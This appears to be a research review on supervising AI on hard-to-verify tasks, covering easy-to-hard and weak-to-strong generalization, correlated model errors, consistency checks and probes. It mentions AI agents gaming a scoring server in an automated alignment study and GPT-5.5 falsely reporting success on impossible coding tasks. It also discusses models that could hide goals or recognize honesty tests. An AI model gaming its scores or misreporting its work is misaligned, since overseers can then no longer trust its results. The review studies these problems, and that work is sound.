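All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. They differ in whether the model was trained on easy questions, hard questions or none. For example, on yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining four or five facts, Llama-2-70B got 60.9% right with no examples, 66.2% with easy examples and 68.3% with hard ones. Easy examples therefore raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, which is 72% of the 7.4-point gain from hard examples.

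| Hard questions | Gap recovered | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 8th-grade science | 96% | ± 10 points |
| College science and mathematics | 97% | ± 59 points |
| Trivia combining 4 or 5 facts | 72% | ± 93 points |
| School mathematics with 6 to 11 steps | 79% | ± 60 points |

The margins of error are wide because the gaps are small. There were only 427 hard trivia questions, so 7.4 points is about 32 questions. The trivia result alone is consistent with easy examples being useless or being better than hard ones. The 8th-grade science results are much more certain.

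A high share also doesn't mean the answers are right. On the school mathematics problems with at least six steps, accuracy stayed below 30% even with hard examples. The formula measures whether easy labels can replace hard ones, not how often the model is wrong, which is what someone relying on an unchecked answer needs to know.

When the researchers trained on much easier questions, the benefit shrank. For college questions, prompts with 8th-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and prompts with 3rd-grade examples recovered 57%. Hase's summary for general readers, *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* (2024), described 3rd-grade training as almost as good as college training. That is compatible with the 57% figure, because if the whole gap is about eight points, recovering 57% of it leaves the model less than four points short.

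Easy labels can be the better choice if hard ones are less reliable. On the high-school and college questions, training on easy data gave better results than training on hard data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Later work found weaker generalization. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked questions from six datasets by difficulty, based on the answers of thousands of language models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. A question counts as hard if mostly the strongest models get it right. Neither training on easy questions nor training on hard ones consistently improved performance across the full range of difficulty.

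Part of the disagreement may come from the definition of "hard". Six of Hase and colleagues' seven measures reflect difficulty for people, but an 8th-grade question can be harder for a model than a college question about a well-documented fact. So training data that people find easy may already cover much of the range that models find difficult. Kordi and colleagues removed this overlap by ranking questions only by the models' answers. Human difficulty better matches a supervisor's situation, since supervisors can label only what people can answer, but the model-based ranking better tests whether a model can go beyond the difficulty of its training data.

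*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compared training sets even further apart in difficulty. It used on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's probabilities for each token. Training on grade-school problems and training on very hard mathematics problems both helped substantially, and the final average scores differed by less than two points. A mixture of difficulties generally did better than either. Because the teacher guided the model throughout training, the result doesn't show that correct labels for grade-school problems would have been enough.

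### Using easy problems to train a judge

Recognizing a good solution is often easier than writing one. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to competition mathematics problems with five official difficulty levels. It trains a reward model, which scores solutions, on problems from levels 1 to 3, then uses it to score solutions to problems from levels 4 and 5. One type of reward model judges each step of a solution, so it can apply what it learned about steps in easy problems to similar steps in hard ones.

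The researchers generated many solutions to each problem and chose the final answer with the highest total score:

chosen answer = the a that maximizes Σ r_i over all solutions i that end in a

Here r_i is the score of solution i. Suppose two solutions end in 12, with scores of 0.2 and 0.3, and one ends in 15, with a score of 0.8. A majority vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15. With 1,024 solutions per problem, this kind of selection raised the accuracy of a model with 34 billion parameters to 52.5% on a test covering all five levels. A majority vote over 256 solutions had reached at most 46.0%. The advantage of weighted voting was larger on the harder problems.

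Training the solver with the reward model was less successful on hard problems. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter model improved from 28.8% to 34.0% overall. It went from 105 to 128 correct answers out of 238 on levels 1 to 3, but only from 39 to 42 out of 262 on levels 4 and 5. Most of the improvement came from problems of the kind that people had labelled.

Sun and colleagues also decided when to stop this training using accuracy on a validation set that covered all five levels, so they needed answers to the hard problems. In programming, a reward model trained on introductory tasks helped choose among 16 solutions to harder ones. The larger model's success rate rose from 6.0% to 10.7% on interview-level tasks and from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100 on competition tasks.

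### When a different lesson carries over

A reward model can also learn something other than what its trainers intended. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 tests in which a reward model is trained on one kind of instruction and then judges responses to another. In each test, the model picks which of two responses follows an instruction better, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

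The results looked very good at first. A reward model based on LLaMA-30B, trained only on Python programming tasks, judged 84% of US history questions correctly. When trained instead on easy visual pattern puzzles, it judged 75% of much harder ones correctly.

Clymer and colleagues then designed tests to distinguish instruction-following from features that usually accompany it. After training on a mixture of ordinary instructions and exam questions, the reward model preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. It also preferred correct answers when the instruction asked for wrong ones, and favoured common misconceptions.

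On 70% of the test examples, the trained reward model chose the response to which the untrained language model assigned a higher probability, but it chose the correct response on only 66%. It was therefore better at predicting likely text than at judging whether a response followed the instruction. The researchers didn't establish why. Larger models generalized better to unfamiliar subjects, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to show whether a model had learned something unintended.

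One benchmark collects 15 of the most difficult tests. Two of them train a model on easy examples and test it on hard ones, one with general instructions and one with code. The best of seven training methods scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 tests. So a reward model may generalize to harder examples but can apply the wrong standard to them. Easy labels can't rule this out if the intended standard and the wrong one agree on every easy example.

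### Strong models with weak teachers

Supervisors may also give labels for the hard questions themselves, with many of the labels wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studied this case by training a small model on correct labels, having it label new examples, and training a much larger model on those labels. It measures success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

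Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "weak-to-strong" is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If these are 60%, 70% and 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied all its teacher's mistakes would have a PGR of 0.

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was comparable to GPT-2. An added training term rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and largest student, this term raised the median share of the gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%.

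On chess puzzles, PGR was above 40% when teacher and student were close in size but near zero with the smallest teachers. The third task, predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, is the most like supervising an AI assistant, and PGR there was usually only about 10%.

Students partly learned their teachers' mistakes. On the language questions, stopping training at the best point raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. But finding that point required correct labels, so the researchers described this method as cheating.

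PGR can also make a teacher look more useful than it is. Suppose the teacher is 60% accurate, the student already gets 78% right with no training, and training on correct labels would raise it to 80%. If the student stays at 78% after training on the teacher's labels, PGR is 18/20, or 0.9, even though training on them didn't improve the student. Hase and colleagues compared against the untrained model for this reason, and their formula would give a score of zero here.

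### Later weak-to-strong studies

According to the theoretical analysis in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student does well only if the teacher generalizes well and has well-calibrated confidence, and the student does not train on the teacher's labels for too long. The paper also proves that, when the predictions are numbers and certain assumptions hold, the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Without correct answers, this disagreement is easy to measure, but the assumptions are hard to check.

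Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, found a way to learn from a weak teacher without copying its weaknesses. They took a small model before and after reinforcement learning and calculated how much the training had changed the probability of each response y to a prompt x:

Δ(y | x) = log π_after(y | x) − log π_before(y | x)

They then rewarded a stronger model for responses that the small model's training had made more likely. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the small model scored 51.3% after its training and the stronger one started at 56.7%. Imitating the small model lowered the stronger one's score to about 50%, while learning only from how training had changed the small model raised it to 63.1%. But the small model had learned from problems with checkable answers, so the method transfers the benefits of checking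 to a larger model and doesn't replace checking.

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic had AI agents look for better methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people spent seven days improving existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, with a teacher of half a billion weights and a student of 4 billion. Agents running Claude reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that each agent could submit its results to a server for scoring, and that the gain vanished in production. Anthropic's technical report describes unexpected ways the agents gamed the score and names overfitting to such scores as a central problem. A search guided by correct answers can find a method that works very well on one test and fails elsewhere.

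### When weak supervision works

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, 2026) provide the clearest evidence that success depends on what a model had already learned. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and graph problems (puzzles about connected points and grids), and weakened the supervision in three ways. They gave the models as few as eight problems, replaced correct labels with wrong ones, or removed the labels and rewarded models for agreeing with their own most common answer or for being confident.

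The Qwen models' pretraining data included a lot of mathematics. With eight training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 percentage points on a standard mathematics test before its training reward levelled off, while Llama3.2-3B-Instruct gained 10.8. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved when 70% of the labels were wrong. The Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong, and so did Qwen on graph problems, which are rare in pretraining text.

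Rewards without labels worked much less well. Only the Qwen models specialized in mathematics improved when rewarded for agreeing with their most common answer. Another model improved at first, then collapsed towards giving the same answer every time, which guarantees agreement. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting.

The Llama models had reached perfect training scores sooner, but often with reasoning that didn't support their answers. Rahman and colleagues concluded that the models were memorizing. To test whether earlier training was the cause, they trained a basic Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. It could then learn from eight problems, from labels of which 70% were wrong, and from its own majority answers. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions did not enable it to learn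 from eight problems or from its majority answers. Because the researchers changed the model's earlier training themselves, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between two companies' models.

### Drawing out knowledge or computing something new

To answer a hard question correctly, a model may recall an answer it has read, apply a method it knows to a new case, or carry out a computation longer or more complex than any it could do before. Labels on easy questions could plausibly help with the first two by showing the model what kind of answer people want, but they don't give it the extra computing steps it would need for the third.

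Most of these experiments appear to draw out knowledge or skills the model already had. Llama-2-70B got 86% of the school science questions right with no examples. Eight solved examples raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 4.8% to 56.2%, but eight examples can't teach a model arithmetic. Hase and colleagues explain their results the same way, but they couldn't rule out that the test questions and answers were in the pretraining data. If they were, the model may have memorized some of the hard answers.

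Rahman and colleagues' experiment required models that could already solve some of the training problems. They kept only problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts, because reinforcement learning otherwise has no correct answer to reward. The smaller models never solved the graph problems, so the researchers could not use those models for that task.

By contrast, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million labelled multiplication problems, and it still failed on larger numbers. Ten easy examples can help a model with college science because its pretraining text covers much of the subject. That text almost certainly doesn't contain the product of two particular 20-digit numbers. For the loop that scrambles a number 10^30 times, the model has no stored answer to recall, and no known method is short enough for it to apply.

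People could still label all these hard questions, so pretraining text may have covered them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* offers some evidence that models don't need to have seen the labels. In one experiment, a model that had learned from unlabelled pictures became much better at classifying them than the weak model that taught it. But classifying a picture still draws on features learned from similar pictures. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses weak-to-strong training as drawing out such features from a simplified network. Its proofs concern whether training finds the right features, not whether the final outputs are correct.

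Defenders of this approach can reply that a supervisor often needs nothing more. If a model can already recognize security flaws in code, training it on easy examples with obvious flaws could be enough to make it report subtle ones. It might still report only the flaws its supervisor would have noticed, but the weak-to-strong results show that training can partly overcome this. The reply is persuasive for tasks the model is already able to do, and there will be more of these as models improve.

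It doesn't help the supervisor identify those tasks. Training may also draw out what sounds likely or what people commonly believe instead of what is correct. Canavan and colleagues built tests around such difficulties, and none of the easy-to-hard methods they tried was reliable.

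## Can a failure be noticed without the right answer?

People can sometimes notice a predictor's mistake without knowing the right answer, though Christiano's case against relying on predictors assumes that nobody can tell when one has gone wrong. If two predictors give different outputs for the same program, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can run the program. How useful such signs are depends on how many mistakes produce no sign.

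### When two predictors agree

Suppose two separately trained predictors are each right on 90% of questions, and each question has nine possible wrong answers. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, both are right 81% of the time. Both are wrong 1% of the time, but they pick the same wrong answer in only a ninth of those cases. An agreed answer is therefore right with probability

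0.81 / (0.81 + 0.0011) ≈ 99.9%

Now suppose that half of each predictor's errors are shared, so that on 5% of questions both give the same wrong answer. On the remaining questions each errs independently about 5.3% of the time. Both are then right on 85.3% of all questions, and the probability falls to

0.853 / (0.853 + 0.05 + 0.0003) ≈ 94.4%

An answer that predictors agree on is still more reliable than a single predictor's answer, which is right only 90% of the time. But it is about 40 times as likely to be wrong as it would be if the predictors' errors were independent. Adding more predictors doesn't remove errors that all of them share.

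Language models share errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten options each, which leaves nine wrong answers, as in the example. There were 160 questions that every model got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these, and 36 did on six more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

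Newer models show the same tendency. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, many from professional exams. On 159 of the 4,264 items given to both models, both were wrong and kept their wrong answers when the question changed form. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about 45 items.

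A common remedy is to pair models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may achieve little. Their models judged whether claims were true, so two models that were both wrong always agreed. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

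p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong 1% of the time if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that to 3.7%. Pairing models from different families lowers only the correlation. Across 15 open-weight models, it reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one comparison, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In a second comparison, which used a different method to read the models' internal activity, that share rose slightly. A more accurate second model can therefore be more useful than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

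### A second model's surprise

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a second model without asking it for an answer. It reads the first model's answer, and they measure how improbable it finds each of the T tokens:

surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token))

For a one-token answer, the score is 1/p, where p is the probability the second model gives that token after reading everything before it. A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore has a score of 100. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability, which correctly marked the answer as suspect.

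The table shows how well three signals separated wrong answers from right ones. The numbers are AUROCs, the chance that a random wrong answer looks more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They are averages over model pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over five percentage points.

| Questions | First model's own uncertainty | Second model's surprise | Comparing both models' answers |
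|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Trivia with a source text | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Trivia from memory | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| School mathematics | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Surprise improved on the first model's own uncertainty most on multiple-choice questions, where a second model of the same size from another family did as well as a much stronger one. On trivia with a source text, a stronger second model helped, probably because models of similar ability lack the same knowledge. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was about as accurate on these questions, the signal fell to 0.42, worse than guessing. On mathematics, surprise was weak, but comparing final answers worked very well. This fits the calculation above, because two models that make different mistakes rarely reach the same wrong number.

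Comparing answers requires the second model to solve the problem itself, which takes much more computation than reading a solution. In every pair that Gorbett and Jana tested, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, and no model had more than 8 billion weights. They did not test a second model weaker than the first, but anyone supervising the most capable model available would have only weaker models to check it.

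### A model's confidence in itself

If only one predictor is available, people can ask it the same question many times and treat the consistency of its answers as a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. The full-size gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and on 48% of those questions that answer was wrong. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

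These models did not reason at length before answering. In a smaller test, the more consistent model was again not the more reliable one. That model, Claude Opus 4.7, does reason internally, and it was wrong on 36% of the questions where its repeated answers largely agreed, compared with 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Zhang and colleagues changed the questions instead of repeating them, for example by rewording them, reordering the options or translating them. Answers that stayed mostly the same across versions were wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 34% for less stable answers. But nearly 90% of the answers were stable, so they still included 60% of all the wrong answers. For 78% of these stable but wrong answers, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version, so further repetition would not have exposed the mistake.

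Asking a model how confident it is doesn't seem to work better than checking whether it agrees with itself. On 50 science questions, Ding found a correlation of 0.21 between gpt-4.1-mini's stated confidence and its correctness, against 0.31 for its agreement with itself, a difference well within the margin of error. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six newer models to work out which answers came from authors of different ages. The correlation between stated confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On this one narrow task, stated confidence varied more with the model than with whether the answer was right.

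### Contradictions between answers

The answers to related questions often have to be consistent with each other, and Christiano's consistency game is based on this idea. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned it into a test for existing models. They look for inputs x₁, …, xₙ that satisfy a known relation P, where P implies that the right answers must satisfy another relation Q. If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong.

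Fluri and colleagues' clearest case is chess, where programs play far better than people. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating the board can't change who is winning. They gave Leela Chess Zero 200,000 such positions in different orientations. Its evaluations, on a scale from −1 to 1, differed between orientations by more than 0.5 for 0.09% of the positions. An algorithm that searched for large differences found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so random tests can make a strong model look more consistent than it is.

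The same method exposed errors in forecasts and legal decisions. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but the total was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. GPT-3.5 was tested on bail decisions for 1,560 defendants. In 78 cases, it denied bail but granted it once the researchers made the criminal record worse.

When a model's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini 350 logic questions in five versions each, using double negations and similar changes. The model got 98.9% of the original questions right, but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. It made at least one mistake on 139 questions, yet its original answer was right for at least 135 of these. Rejecting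 the original answers to these 139 questions would therefore mostly reject right answers. With more reasoning, the model got all five versions right for 85.4% of the questions.

Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster can pass several of their checks by giving every event a probability of 50%. Actual models with more consistent conditional probabilities did tend to forecast better, with a correlation of up to 0.92, but other checks were poor indicators of accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate.

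Gorbett and colleagues measured how many shared errors such checks miss. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error that anyone can see without knowing arithmetic. If both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are also wrong, but their answers are consistent, so the check misses the error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset.

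### Reading a judgement from inside the model

A model's internal activity may distinguish true statements from false ones even when its output doesn't. Researchers look for this distinction with a probe, a simple classifier that takes that activity as input. Canavan and colleagues tested whether probes and prompts can draw out a model's judgement on hard questions when people have labels only for easy ones, or no labels at all.

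The researchers tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights, which answered without written reasoning. They added "yes" or "no" to a statement, recorded the model's activity for both versions, and scored the statement by the difference along one direction. One probe learned this direction from labelled comparisons of two numbers. Another, contrast-consistent search (CCS), was trained without labels to find a direction that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. A third used the direction along which the differences between the versions varied most. The researchers also tried prompts, including one in which the model repeatedly labelled examples for itself.

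CCS relies on consistency, which many properties other than truth can satisfy. For example, a statement is either left-wing or not, so a probe that had found political leaning instead of truth could give a statement and its negation opposite scores with equal confidence. Canavan and colleagues built three kinds of test around this and similar problems.

**Prominent irrelevant features.** The researchers took school mathematics problems with one right and one wrong solution and added a remark that a professor favoured one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, perhaps because these features are less prominent to the models. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced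 labels that matched political leaning better than correctness.

**Imbalanced data.** People looking for rare misconduct may have almost no examples of it. The researchers used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malicious program. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons, which never uses those sequences, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Several methods did poorly even with balanced data, partly because they picked up features such as answer length.

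**Questions without a determinate answer.** The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which should have received scores in the middle. They measured the contribution of the mathematics scores to the total spread:

Var(mathematics scores) / (2 · Var(all scores))

This figure is 50% if both groups have the same distribution of scores and close to 100% if the political scores cluster in the middle. Every method without full labels stayed below 60%, including some that were good at separating correct from incorrect mathematics. Some methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics, and the self-labelling prompt marked all the liberal answers as correct.

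No method was reliable on any of the three challenges. Combining many probes, or adding the easy labels to CCS, helped only in some tests. The results may overstate how well the probes trained without labels work. Training without labels finds a direction but doesn't determine which end of it means "true". The researchers chose the end that scored better, which required correct answers.

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test weak-to-strong training, more elaborate consistency conditions or methods that retrain the whole model, and that they did not consider models that deliberately interfere. They also acknowledge that mixing mathematics with politics is unrealistic. Their warning about silent failure is still persuasive. These methods look good on ordinary benchmarks, which have balanced data and clear answers, but the detector of hidden lawbreaking they have in mind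 could face all three problems at once without anyone noticing the cases it missed. They recommend testing methods on data that contain the difficulties of the intended use.

### Spot checks and short stand-ins

When answers can be confirmed, but only with a lot of work, people can check a random sample. If m random checks find no error, the true error rate is below 3/m with 95% confidence, so 300 checks without an error support a rate under 1%. In the agreement example, 100 checks of agreed answers would find at least one error more than 99% of the time if half the errors were shared, but only about 13% of the time if they were independent. People can therefore use a modest sample to test whether agreement is reliable, and Zhang and colleagues recommend doing so before relying on consistency in a new field.

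Random checks rarely find rare errors. If a predictor is wrong once in a million cases, a thousand checks have a 0.1% chance of finding a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues tried to choose better cases by training a detector on the internal activity of two models. Among claims the two models agreed on, 31% to 48% of the tenth that the detector ranked most suspicious were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of a random sample. The detector's average AUROC fell from 0.82 to about 0.65 on datasets it wasn't trained on. Checks chosen this way also can't replace random ones for estimating the overall error rate, because they deliberately favor suspicious cases.

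Neither kind of check works for the loop with 10^30 passes. For such cases, people can build short inputs with features that are rare in short inputs but common in long ones. When two random million-digit numbers are added, some carry almost always passes through at least five columns. With eight-digit numbers this happens only about once in 75,000 sums, but anyone can construct an example, such as 10,999,999 + 20,000,001, and check the answer. For sorting, the constructed inputs were shuffled consecutive integers, which exposed the networks that would fail on longer lists.

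This test gives direct evidence about a failure at lengths nobody can check. But the tester has to know which features become common at those lengths, and there may be nobody who knows this for the scrambling loop. A short input also can't reproduce problems caused by length itself, such as positions that never occurred in training.

### What a clean result is worth

| Signal | What an alarm establishes | What raises no alarm |
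|---|---|---|
| Two predictors disagree | at least one is wrong | errors they share |
| Low confidence or a low probe score | an error is more likely | confident errors |
| Answers contradict one another | at least one is wrong | consistent errors |
| A spot check fails | this answer is wrong | rare errors, and errors on cases nobody can check |
| A short stand-in fails | the predictor hasn't learned the general rule | failures from unknown features or from length itself |

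A clean result can still raise the odds that an answer is right, as agreement did in the example. But Gorbett and colleagues proved that unlabelled answers alone can't rule out that all the agreed claims are false. If two models accept a claim and reject its opposite, their answers look the same whichever of the two is true. To rule this out, people have to assume something about how the models err, such as that their errors are independent, and they can test that assumption only on questions whose answers they can obtain.

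## What follows for supervising AI on tasks too hard to verify

Many people hope to use AI to judge research, where the hardest cases have no known answers to check against. Suppose researchers conclude that a new AI model is honest because it passed ten honesty tests. Someone has to decide whether those tests would have exposed a dishonest model. An AI making this judgement is in much the same position as a network predicting the output of a program nobody can run.

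### From long computations to research arguments

Whether a system predicts computations or judges arguments, developers can score it only on cases that somebody can check, and a good score may come from a shortcut. A system that judges arguments may approve whatever is well written, much as a network may add correctly until it meets a long carry. Features that are rare in easy cases can also become common in hard ones. For example, a short argument may rest on two studies, while a long one rests on fifty, several of which use the same data. Developers may not notice when the system fails for either reason.

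A program's output is a definite number, whereas experts can read the same argument carefully and still disagree about it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A grader that agrees with such reviewers 90% of the time is therefore not necessarily right 90% of the time.

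The training signal differs too. The addition networks learned from correct answers supplied by a computer. When people's approval is the reward, training reinforces whatever they approve of, including mistakes they overlook. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect the remaining errors to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They also note that GPT-5.5, when given impossible coding tasks, falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Testers caught these false reports because they knew the tasks were impossible.

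Finally, adding 100-digit numbers is the same task as adding short ones, only longer, but judging a long argument may require a skill that short arguments don't test. For example, suppose each of the ten honesty tests has a 30% chance of missing a dishonest model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, such as that the model can't tell when it is being tested, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%. A grader could judge each test correctly and still, by treating them as independent, underestimate this chance by a factor of more than 10,000.

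These differences mostly make computation the easier setting, so networks' failures there are a reason to worry about research arguments, and their successes may not carry over. But research arguments may be easier in two other ways. A conclusion with several independent lines of support can survive a few errors, whereas one wrong step ruins the result of a scrambling loop. Language models have also read many arguments and criticisms of them, so they may already have some of the skill they need.

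### Training proxies and true tasks

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan for handing AI safety research over to AI agents. Each generation of agents works with human researchers to estimate how likely it is that the next generation is secretly pursuing goals of its own. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the work. The estimate involves fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and training on human feedback would pass those flaws on to the agents. In physics, later experiments eventually exposed such mistakes, but a dangerous AI wrongly judged safe could cause a catastrophe before anyone discovers the error.

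One alternative is to train a model on an easier task, the training proxy, in the hope that it will also do well on the task that matters, the true task. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Those predictions can be checked, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, a model could predict their results perfectly and still design useless experiments.

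Some developers already plan to use tasks with verified answers as proxies for tasks that are too hard to verify. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organization Transluce to train a model on many oversight tasks with verified answers, then use it to answer questions such as whether another AI model has an objective it wouldn't admit to.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, the case for relying on a proxy depends on three claims:

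1. Doing well on the proxy reliably indicates doing well on the true task.
2. This link survives the move from training to real use.
3. The model's performance also survives that move.

Experiments on length generalization test whether a model trained on short inputs still performs well on longer ones. They hardly test whether skill at a proxy task carries over to the true task, because short and long sums follow the same rule. Success in these experiments therefore doesn't show whether learning to predict test results teaches a model to design good tests.

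Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move to deployment, since developers can keep training a model on data collected there. This could keep the model accurate on the proxy, but it wouldn't reveal that the proxy had stopped measuring what it was meant to measure. For example, honesty tests might work until AI models learn to recognize them. Developers could then retrain a predictor of test results every week, and it would still predict the results accurately even though the tests no longer measured honesty.

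Developers could validate a proxy in two ways. They could learn enough about generalization to predict, without testing the true task, which proxies will work. This seems a long way off, given that Gatmiry and colleagues needed the right answers for long lists to learn which of two sorting methods to trust. Developers could instead get better at evaluating the true task, for example through debate, and then test whether training on the proxy has worked.

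A method that evaluates the true task could also supply the training signal directly, which would make the proxy unnecessary. Bowkis and colleagues reply that it may take fewer resources to train on the proxy and use the other method only to confirm the result. They also expect that dividing a task into parts will still leave some judgements to make, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a real one. Dividing the task helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often this is true of safety research.

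### The case for broad training on verifiable tasks

Dario Amodei, a co-author of *AI safety via debate* and now chief executive of Anthropic, expects training on verifiable tasks to carry over to others. He explained why to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and did not generalize well to other kinds. GPT-2, whose training text covered much more of the internet, did generalize. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. The aim is to make the model general, and developers don't need to cover every skill.

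He told Patel, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He was almost certain that AI would master tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel, but he kept a "little bit of fundamental uncertainty" about them. If he is wrong, he expects that models will have mastered everything verifiable and that much of this ability will have carried over to the hard-to-verify tasks, but not enough to master them.

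The comparison with GPT-2 is good evidence that broad training carries over from some checkable tasks to others, but weaker evidence that it carries over to tasks no one can score. Researchers could see GPT-2 generalize because they could score its predictions on every kind of existing text, where the next word is already known.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss the same interview and offer another explanation for models' skill at fuzzy tasks such as writing. People can reliably tell good writing from bad, so models could have learned to write well from human feedback. That would not help with tasks where people's feedback is unreliable. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, says Amodei is mostly right but predicts that models will do less well outside the tasks they trained on. It adds that more work is verifiable than one might think if we count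 each part of a task separately.

Amodei was predicting what models will be able to do. A supervisor also needs to know how often they are wrong. A model that makes a great discovery on its tenth attempt could still be bad at judging whether its other nine attempts were right.

### Transfer between subjects

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning. Average accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the training had covered and fell by 3.19 points in others. The results varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular model. One coding model gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 points on code and 24 elsewhere.

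Similarity between subjects explained part of the pattern. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on a group of tests that included law, medicine and finance. Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems from one area. Overall, none improved significantly outside its own area.

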